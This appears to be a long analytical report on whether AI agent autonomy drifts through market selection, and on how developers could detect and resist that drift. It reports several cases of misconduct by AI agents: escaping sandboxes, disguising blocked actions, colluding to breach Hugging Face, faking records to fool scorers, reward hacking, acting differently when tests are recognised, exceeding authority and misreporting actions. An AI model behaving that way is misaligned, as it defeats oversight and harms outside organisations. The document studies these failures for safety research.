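OpenAI's main argument for gradual change rests on *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a series of increasingly useful systems and learning from each one. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that OpenAI once expected human-level AI to arrive as a sudden jump, so it treated early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to require and at first withheld GPT-2, its 2019 language model. OpenAI now expects continuous progress, in which experience with the current system is the best preparation for the next one. Use exposes failures that theory would miss, and society has time to adjust.

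If autonomy rises a little with each release, every release tests a small change that the company can withdraw. People also keep control over which versions survive, a point central to the domestication argument. A company that designs a highly autonomous agent and launches it all at once gets no feedback from use until the whole system is running.

The long-running model is one example of how this can work. It often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped. In one test, the benchmark's instructions were to publish results on the code-sharing site GitHub, but OpenAI told the model to post them only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and published them on GitHub. In another case, an automatic check blocked the model's attempt to get at other systems' private solutions, so it disguised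 the attempt.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this behavior. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged the rest to be minor. Several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious circumvention.

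The pause could not undo everything. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries credited it. The training method did no harm by spreading, but a leaked password would have been just as hard to take back.

Limited trials can also miss rare failures. If a serious failure occurs once in 10,000 sessions, a trial of 1,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 sessions. If the failure occurs only in sessions longer than a day, at the same rate, and only 1% of sessions last that long, a 95% chance requires about three million sessions. Developers therefore learn more slowly from iterative deployment as tasks get longer, and each failure can do more damage.

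According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the burden of proof in the company's safety statement, which he argued leans toward releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This matters for selected agency because small increases in risk add up, while no single release may ever produce such evidence. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that OpenAI's plan for superintelligence relies on unproven assumptions. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. To apply that condition, someone has to track how risk accumulates across releases.

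### Services instead of a single agent

Eric Drexler made a different argument for gradual development in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. He expected AI *services*, each performing a limited task with limited time and resources, rather than the single goal-pursuing mind that studies of superintelligence usually imagined. He argued that together these services could do everything a superintelligent agent could do, including developing new services, without any part pursuing an open-ended goal.

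Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler still holds that people can direct very capable AI through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that have their own agendas. If buyers mostly want limited jobs done cheaply, selection should favor systems that stop when the job is done, since further activity costs money.

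Drexler's account is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation, and only the forecast supports the case for selection. Limiting services and deciding which of them may communicate are forms of design. In 2023 Drexler wrote that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected. He knew of no persuasive argument that such agents were more valuable or safer than services, yet thought people would probably build them. He also warned that Darwinian pressures encourage agent-like tendencies over time. Dots and Duet, which handle ongoing responsibilities across many apps, fit that warning better than they fit his forecast.

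Some alignment researchers worry less about agents built on language models. They argue that a model that predicts text has no lasting goal of its own, so the agent's goals come mostly from prompts and surrounding software that people can read and change. The model may play a character with preferences, but those preferences should stay weak if the software doesn't keep it in one role for an entire task. This argument is reasonable for agents that developers assemble from a chatbot and a few tools, but weaker for models with extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks, because that training rewards results as well as good predictions.

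### No specification to check against

One argument that selected agency is riskier is that it is harder to test. If a company has specified that its agent must never change a customer's files without permission, testers can count any unapproved change as a failure. Without a specification, they can only compare the agent with its predecessor, which may have made unapproved changes too.

An agent's goals may also be by-products of whatever earned reward in training. *If Anyone Builds It* describes AIs as "grown, not crafted" and cites Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example. When asked to write a program that passed certain tests, the model sometimes wrote one that returned the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Some users reported that it then hid these shortcuts in other files. Neither the users nor Anthropic had asked for this, but training had apparently rewarded cheating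 that escaped detection.

Gradual change also provides no obvious point for a review, because a series of small updates can give an agent permissions that would have prompted a review if the company had proposed them all at once.

Selection can also favor agents that only look safe. Suppose 20 of 100 checkpoints exceed their permissions, and a monitor catches 15 of them. If the developer discards those 15, the share that exceed their permissions falls from 20% to about 6% (5 of 85), but the monitor detects none of the five that remain.

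Designed agents have this problem too if their developers choose checkpoints in the same way. A specification helps most when the developer also holds back some tests for the final review and never trains or selects on their results.

### Long tasks and goal-directed persistence

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues that success at long tasks and goal-directed behavior are more or less the same thing. Large projects run into surprises, and a system that switched targets at every obstacle would rarely finish. A system that reliably finishes must therefore keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this "wanting" in a behaviorist sense, with no claim about feelings. A blender would be goal-directed in this sense if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself back in, but not if it only blended the apples put into it.

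Soares also claims, with less support, that an AI's target need not be the one that training rewarded. Human evolution rewarded reproduction but produced people who want good food and admiring friends, and who invented birth control. An AI that is good at removing obstacles might therefore pursue a target that nobody chose, and treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

If Soares is right about persistence, two agents that are equally good at long tasks would be about equally persistent, whether or not anyone had reviewed their overall autonomy. The origin of that autonomy would then matter less than it seems. The main advantage of design would be that developers could decide not to build such an agent at all.

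Drexler's work suggests in reply that goals can have limits. An agent might work hard on a one-week job and then have no reason to resist being switched off, because its goal doesn't extend beyond that week. Developers can also divide a long project among several services, so that no single service has the overall goal. Soares could answer that the combined system still steers toward the goal, but people may find it easier to inspect and interrupt a system made of separate parts.

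OpenAI's long-running model was better at long tasks than earlier models and also more likely to push past restrictions, as Soares would expect. But OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training the model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. At least some of the overstepping may therefore have come from forgetting the rules rather than from pursuing a goal in spite of them.

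### The case for and against deliberate design

A designer can decide before training what an agent should do when it can't complete a task, and reward that behavior. Reviewers can also assess the model, tools and permissions together, and reject the combination even if they would accept each part.

A designer's specification can be wrong or incomplete, and training may not produce what it describes. A designer can also aim for more autonomy than the market would select. An army or an ambitious laboratory, for example, could order an agent that never asks for approval, though many buyers prefer one that sometimes does.

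A designer can also give a system very little agency. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues proposed *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would indicate how uncertain their outputs are, so the system could report several plausible explanations instead of confidently choosing one. Researchers could use it to find promising experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for an agent by blocking actions it estimates are too likely to cause harm.

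The proposal is attractive because it is meant to keep scientific ability without training a system to pursue goals. The system would still have to compete with systems that act, and Gwern's argument about the drawbacks of involving people applies directly. A customer could also connect it to software that carries out whatever it predicts will work best, making it part of an agent. Avoiding agency therefore requires controlling both how developers train the system and how customers use it.

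### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret value. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work separately, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared internal service. About 700 helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

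An early report in Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers that would let them pass the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Many had already found a way to calculate the secret value without using the intended weakness. This counted as failure under their instructions, so they looked for ways to make the result appear legitimate.

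OpenAI's scoring software didn't check how an agent had obtained the value, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they already had. Their days of hacking didn't improve their scores or give OpenAI a valid measurement. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others. Neither OpenAI's intentions nor the actual score fully explains this behavior.

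OpenAI had designed its agents to be persistent, but nobody had specified this conduct. OpenAI's technical report traces part of it to selection during training. Agents had earned reward when they got around the limits of their environment, and this became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. OpenAI also trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes that this led some agents to cooperate through unofficial channels too, which training then reinforced.

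OpenAI is the only source for this account of the training, because METR's investigation did not cover the training. METR's own findings are also limited, because its team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the records. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

Impossible tasks contributed to the trouble. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes plans to reward models for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. A specification that covered impossible tasks might have included such rewards from the start.

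Several earlier events could have led to a wider review. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. After agents overloaded the shared service in early July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing, although the leaders handling the problem didn't understand why the messages mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Staff had fixed individual faults without asking what the agents could now do in combination.

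The incident also weakens the case for iterative deployment, because the damage came from a model the company hadn't deployed. Gradual release offers no protection if a laboratory runs thousands of more capable agents before releasing them. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" and fears it could be the last one. People can learn from failures only if the early ones are visible and they can recover from them.

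Supporters of gradual deployment can point out that the test lacked many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. OpenAI found that its standard product instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems in this test. That finding also supports the view that prompts and software strongly affect what a language-model agent pursues. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

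The agents' communication is a problem for Drexler's argument. He suggested that AI systems are unlikely to collude if they have different abilities and roles and keep no memory of earlier interactions. Most of these agents were copies of one model, and they used the shared service as a common memory. Some refused to take part in the attack, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the message board at the time joined in. Dividing work among many agents doesn't limit what they can do together if they can create their own ways to communicate.

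Some agents also tried to look compliant. At least 20% of those in METR's sample showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7% successfully faked parts of it in small tests. The changes were meant to fool the automatic scorer, and METR found no case in which agents planned to fool people. The agents seemed much less inclined to hide their written reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but it may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning. If so, developers can keep some evidence more trustworthy by not using it to select models.

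### What would settle the disagreement

The two sides disagree on several points that observation could help to settle.

| Point of disagreement | Would support gradual selection | Would support specifying and reviewing the total |
|---|---|---|
| Does limited use reveal dangers in time? | Serious failures appear first in mild forms during small trials | Serious failures appear first at full scale or before release |
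| Can companies reverse a step? | They withdraw permissions and the harm stops | The harm persists, or customers depend too much on the agent |
| Do long tasks bring unwanted persistence? | Agents get better at long tasks and still stop at limits | Agents push past limits more often as tasks get longer |
| Do limited services meet demand? | Buyers keep choosing them over general agents | Buyers or developers keep combining them into general agents |
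| Does a specification survive training? | Specified agents overstep as often as others | Specified agents overstep less in unfamiliar situations |

Soares's view complicates the row on persistence. If even carefully specified agents push past limits more as tasks get longer, that would be evidence against building such agents, whether their agency is selected or designed.

After the Hugging Face incident, METR proposed that independent investigators examine the root causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misconduct, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Gradual correction would look more promising if removing a faulty reward also stopped similar misconduct on unrelated tasks, but fixing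 one reward at a time would not be enough if the misconduct returned in another form.

OpenAI's plan to reward safe stopping would also allow a direct comparison. A developer could train two copies of one checkpoint on the same tasks, rewarding only one copy for recognizing impossible tasks and stopping, and then test both on a new kind of impossible task. If the copies were equally good at solvable tasks but the rewarded copy stayed within its permissions more often, specifying that behavior would have made the agent safer without making it less capable.

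## How to detect unplanned drift toward autonomy

Noticing that agents have become more autonomous requires comparing old and new versions on the same measure. Several measures exist, but each covers only part of autonomy and can change for reasons unrelated to drift.

### Four kinds of indicator

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, named four characteristics that go with greater agency, especially in combination:

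- underspecification: how far a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human in between
- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if built to achieve a particular measurable objective
- long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over a long period

Nobody can read these off a product directly, so a detector needs indicators.

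| What it observes | Indicators | Who can see it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior on fixed tasks | How often the agent asks, makes unrequested changes or exceeds its scope | The developer, and outside testers with access | The model may recognize the test and act differently |
| Product settings | Default permissions, tools, memory, background running | Anyone who reads the documentation or tries the product | Users change the defaults, and documentation may be out of date |
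| Usage | Length of runs, interventions, share of sessions with automatic approval | The developer, unless it publishes the data | Faster models and new kinds of customers change the figures |
| Development choices | Rewards for asking and acting, share of agentic tests in launch announcements | Staff see the rewards, anyone can count the tests | Rewards can have unintended effects, and announcements serve marketing |

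The share of agentic tests is the easiest indicator to collect and probably the weakest. If five of the ten tests in an announcement are agentic and the company drops two question-answering tests from the next one because every model now passes them, the share rises from 50% to 63% even if training hasn't changed.

The indicators work best together. Claude Code's longest runs grew between model releases, so testing each new model would not have revealed the growth. Cursor might not have foreseen from the reward definition that Composer would stop editing code, but it noticed the change by tracking the model's behavior.

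### Autonomy scales and the AI Agent Index

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role and argues that developers can choose the level separately from the agent's capability.

| Level | User's role | When the agent involves the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
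| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when something blocks it or an action needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | Never; the user can only watch or switch the agent off |

Levels from different scales don't match, so a trend line that mixed them would be meaningless. For example, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also presents a scale by Morris and colleagues, on which the AI is the consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3.

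*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five user roles to 30 prominent agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. Chat assistants mostly operated at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business customers typically set up their agents at level 1 or 2, but the finished agents often ran at levels 3 to 5, started by an event such as a new email. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that ran autonomously had none.

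The index relies on public information and correspondence with developers, and its researchers did not test how the agents behave. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries. Only four agents had safety reports covering the agent itself as well as the underlying model.

According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, autonomy levels are rising as releases accelerate. This can't be confirmed by comparing the index's two editions, because the first, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), used different criteria for inclusion. The newer edition also leaves out products that can't reach autonomy level 2, so if a company replaced an agent with a simple chatbot, the product would disappear from the index instead of lowering the average autonomy level.

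A yearly snapshot also becomes outdated quickly. Staufer and colleagues recorded that command-line agents required confirmation for file edits and commands. Anthropic ended that default for many Claude Code users eight months after the snapshot's cutoff date.

### Measuring an agent's level

Feng and colleagues propose an *assisted evaluation*, in which the agent first attempts tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, a person or another AI becomes more involved each round, first giving approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its autonomy level.

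This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which may differ from how much it seeks. An agent that would ask a question if a helper were available, but can finish without an answer, gets level 5. More capable models would therefore reach higher levels even if they asked as often as before. To detect drift, evaluators would also have to keep a helper available in every round and count the agent's requests.

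Running agents to measure their autonomy costs money and can do damage, so *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores the code that connects a model to its tools instead. It rates ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework, on five attributes: the actions available, the environment, how agents interact, human involvement, and how well people can observe the system. Human involvement can be judged from a setting that makes an agent consult a person always, only about when to stop, or never. Seven of the ten got the highest autonomy rating on this attribute.

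The three raters agreed fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.64, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But kappa was only 0.30 for the available actions, so a change in that rating could come from a change of rater. Code inspection can catch a loosened approval rule, and it could cover many versions with little effort, but it can't detect a change in the model itself. If a developer put a new model into the same code and it requested approval half as often, the score would stay the same. Outsiders also can't inspect most commercial agents this way, since 23 of the 30 in the AI Agent Index are fully closed source.

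### Overreach in system cards

A *system card* is a safety report that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has some of the most detailed figures on unrequested and out-of-scope actions and compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Behavior in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
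| Retried or bypassed an action that an automatic reviewer had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked an off-limits service during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unauthorized or harmful outcome in office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. For a more realistic comparison, it took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had both models write a new one. Another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor graded the results from 0 to 4, with 3 meaning that a reasonable user would not expect the behavior and would strongly object. Sol received 73 flags graded 3 or higher, and Astra received 34.

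Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials. In one severe case, a user asked Astra to set up an agent that would run every hour and fix failing code checks. Astra gave the agent every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. A review of OpenAI's own default settings would miss this increase in the agent's autonomy, because Astra made the change.

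OpenAI's figures are evidence against a steady rise in initiative, at least between Sol and Astra. But Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack, so it is a low standard, and a comparison with a model from 2025 would reveal more about drift. Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI also made it the model behind its always-on dots, so the product settings allowed more autonomy even though overreach on tests had fallen.

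By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was more prone than its predecessor to "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", although its overall rate of misaligned behavior was similarly low. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, says that overeager and persistent actions were the most common theme in feedback from internal users. OpenAI and Anthropic use different tests, so these reports can't show which company's models overreach more.

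Counting how often a model asks for permission can also mislead. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises, and OpenAI's card includes the results. Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A test should therefore record whether the model waits for an answer and respects it.

### How many tasks a test needs

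Suppose version 1 of an agent makes an unrequested change in 2% of tasks, and the developer wants to notice if a later version does so in 4%. The usual formula for the number of tasks per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 tasks.

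Now suppose the rate rises by half a percentage point with each release, and the developer runs 1,140 tasks on every version.

| Version | True rate | Chance of detection against the previous version | Chance of detection against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 11% | 33% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 10% | 59% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 9% | 80% |

Comparing each version with the previous one is unlikely to detect the increase at any release, even though the rate doubles over four releases. Detecting the first half-percentage-point increase reliably would take about 13,800 tasks per version. Comparing each version with a fixed first version becomes more likely to detect the drift without extra tasks, because the differences add up. Repeating this comparison after every release raises the risk of a false alarm to as much as 20% over four releases, so the developer should use a stricter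 threshold or test for a trend across all versions.

The formula also assumes that the results are independent. Running 114 tasks ten times each produces 1,140 results, but an agent that oversteps on a task once will often overstep on it again. If results from the same task have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,140 results contain about as much information as 310 independent ones.

Detecting changes in rare, serious actions requires much larger tests. A fall like the one OpenAI measured, from 73 to 34 severe flags in 54,218 tasks, would take about 30,000 tasks per model to detect with the same reliability. Few outside testers could run that many, so they would do better to count milder, more common overreach and leave the rarest kinds to developers.

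### Models that recognize tests

A model may be more careful when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model makes unrequested changes in 4% of the tasks it takes for real work and in none that it recognizes as tests. If the share of tests it recognizes rises from 10% to 50%, the measured rate falls from 3.6% to 2%, although its behavior in real work hasn't changed.

When OpenAI replayed employee tasks, Astra's reasoning included mentions of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. After OpenAI removed every task in which either model's reasoning included such a mention, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Recognizing the test therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement in that replay, unless Astra often recognized it without writing this down. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested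 in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

Awareness of being tested is also difficult to measure. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than recent models did, but data from Petri, an automated testing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

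Replaying real work makes a model less likely to recognize a test, but OpenAI replayed only one turn per task, which can't reveal overreach that builds up over a long session. Monitoring live use avoids the problem of artificial tests. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour round of alignment tests before making it available internally as an agent, but *Section 4a* reports that the most concerning behaviors appeared only later, in monitored internal use. But live results change with the work people assign, so they can't replace fixed tasks.

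### Changing software and retired versions

In OpenAI's office tests, Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38% of the relevant cases without instructions on when to ask, and in 7.4% with them. Astra did so in 6.8% without the instructions. Giving Sol the instructions therefore reduced unauthorized transactions nearly as much as replacing it with Astra.

A developer that changes a model and its software at the same time should test all four combinations of the old and new versions. If unrequested actions rise only with the new software, the developer can look there for the cause. Testing every combination isn't always possible, because an old model may not work with new tools.

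Fixed tasks also become outdated as products change. OpenAI tested dots on series of related tasks, in which the agent had to work out how its permissions changed from one task to the next. The agent moderately violated its scope in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. A set of single tasks from 2025 would not reveal this problem, so developers have to add new tests while keeping the old ones.

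Even small revisions to a test make results hard to compare. After OpenAI updated its test of blocked actions in September 2026, the rate for Sol rose from 5% to 7.3%. If OpenAI had already retired Sol and the next model had scored 7% on the updated test, that model would have looked worse than Sol even though it was slightly better. Sol's rate of attacks on the off-limits service also changed, from 55.4% to 59.6%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives 48% for what appears to be the same test.

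Developers can avoid false trends by running each old version on the new test before retiring that version. OpenAI did this for Sol and Astra. But if developers compare each version only with the next, small errors add up over successive versions. It would be safer to keep the first version available for testing after customers can no longer use it.

### Telling planned from unplanned change

A behavioral test can detect a change but cannot establish whether the developer wanted it. That requires a record of what the developer intended before it trained or released the new version. Feng and colleagues' proposed *autonomy certificates* could partly serve this purpose. A developer would submit its agent to an outside body, with evidence that the agent operates at or below a stated level of autonomy. The body would test the agent and issue a certificate for that level. The developer would have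 to renew the certificate whenever it changed the model, tools or environment.

Five levels are too coarse to catch gradual drift, since an agent whose unrequested actions rose from 2% to 4% could stay at level 4 throughout, so the record would also need numbers. Suppose a company states that its agent should make unrequested changes in at most 3% of test tasks. If the next version reaches 4% without the company first raising its limit, the rise was unplanned, even if managers like the result.

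Limits can also drift through a series of approved changes, so the record should include the original limit and the reasons for the current total. An outside body should hold a dated copy so that the company can't later claim an accident was planned.

Unplanned change can have causes other than selection, so to check whether selection contributed, the developer would need to keep test results for the checkpoints it rejected. If those checkpoints asked questions more often than the released ones, release after release, the choice of checkpoints probably contributed to the drift.

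### A minimal published panel

A developer could publish the following panel with every major release.

| Item | What exists today |
|---|---|
| Rates of asking and of unrequested actions on at least 1,140 fixed tasks, some clear and some with a missing detail | OpenAI publishes rates of overreach, but on tests designed to provoke it |
| The same rates for the previous version and a fixed first version | OpenAI compares Astra with its predecessor; long comparisons with one fixed version are missing |
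| Results with and without the product's instructions | OpenAI has published these for its office tests |
| How often the model mentions being tested | OpenAI and Apollo Research have published rates for Astra |
| A dated list of changes to default permissions, tools, memory and background running | Release notes contain parts of it, and the AI Agent Index provides snapshots |
| Length of runs, interventions and use of automatic approval | Anthropic has published some of these for Claude Code |
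| Intended limits on autonomy, and changes to rewards for asking or acting | Certificates are only a proposal, and Cursor has described a few reward changes |

The fixed tasks should include both clear and incomplete requests, because a system can easily keep its rate of unrequested actions low by asking about everything. The developer should also keep some of the tasks secret, as it would for a final review.

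Developers can use any version they still run as the fixed first version, so they don't have to recover their earliest models to begin, but the panel would not detect any drift that happened before that version.

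## Whether developers, buyers and governments can resist the selection

Detecting drift changes nothing unless somebody holds the agent back, which usually means losing time or sales. Some corrections require little sacrifice. Cursor changed one reward, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic went further by stopping training runs and, in one case, abandoning a model shortly before its planned release.

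### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview | Discarded |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month |
| Before July 20 | OpenAI | Internal use of its long-running model | Not disclosed |
| Announced August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
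| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some |
| September 20 | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, but a successor followed after 50 days |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI paused its long-running model after staff saw it get around restrictions. It restored access with new, deliberately cautious safeguards, and has since tuned them to interrupt staff less often. OpenAI says this has not weakened them. Impatience with interruptions also helped to loosen Claude Code's permission rules, so safeguards added after a failure can come under the same pressure as older ones.

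The effects of OpenAI's two-week pause in August are better documented. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold even after the pause ended. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra still reached customers in September.

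The new monitoring will be a bigger disadvantage to OpenAI than the two weeks were, because it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. A rival that skipped such monitoring could do about 20% more of that work on the same machines for as long as OpenAI kept monitoring.

OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company then set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1 with internet access blocked. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, so the public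 fix also protects rivals, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed this, but the two groups had not verified the fix.

The September pause applied to training and internal use but not to products. OpenAI launched dots on September 29, two days before the pause ended. The company therefore gave an existing model more freedom to act unprompted during the same 11 days in which it stopped training more capable ones.

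The day before the dots launch, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that tests had found the model went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back and did not always report its actions accurately. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The decision is also the clearest known case of a developer selecting against initiative, because OpenAI had built the model to need less human help and rejected it partly because it exceeded its authority.

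Whether this lowered initiative for long depends on the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on November 17. Mowshowitz described a tendency to expand assignments, which resembles the fault that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, although doing extra work is less serious than exceeding permissions. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first public model that OpenAI rates "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

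The shelving probably cost OpenAI little, though the company has published no sales figures that would settle this. It continued to sell GPT-6 Astra, and rivals moved ahead only about a week before the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on some coding benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat GPT-6 Astra on a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, at a lower price. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates these two releases to November 9 and 10. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 62 on the index, against 60 for Carbon and 65 for Fable 5.2.

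### Anthropic's pledge and its freezes

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic limited the pledge to cases where it has a significant lead over its competitors. The change makes some sense, because a company that pauses while level with its rivals may only fall behind. But a company with close rivals is also under the most pressure to cut corners, and the pledge no longer applies in that situation.

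*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several times that year when Anthropic still held back. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. By spring, staff were creating training environments faster than the company could check them. Anthropic froze all changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could cheat, and readmitted the flagged environments only once they were fixed. In a related security effort, it moved about 150 product engineers to other work and stopped developing most new features.

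To learn what such defects can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tried repeatedly to get around monitoring. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. The experiment exaggerates the danger, because a normal training run contains a much smaller share of faulty environments, but it is still good evidence that a developer can reduce harmful persistence by repairing its own rewards, whatever its rivals do.

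The repairs were incomplete. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also broken into three real organizations' systems during outside tests. In a later assessment of these incidents, it acknowledged that its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

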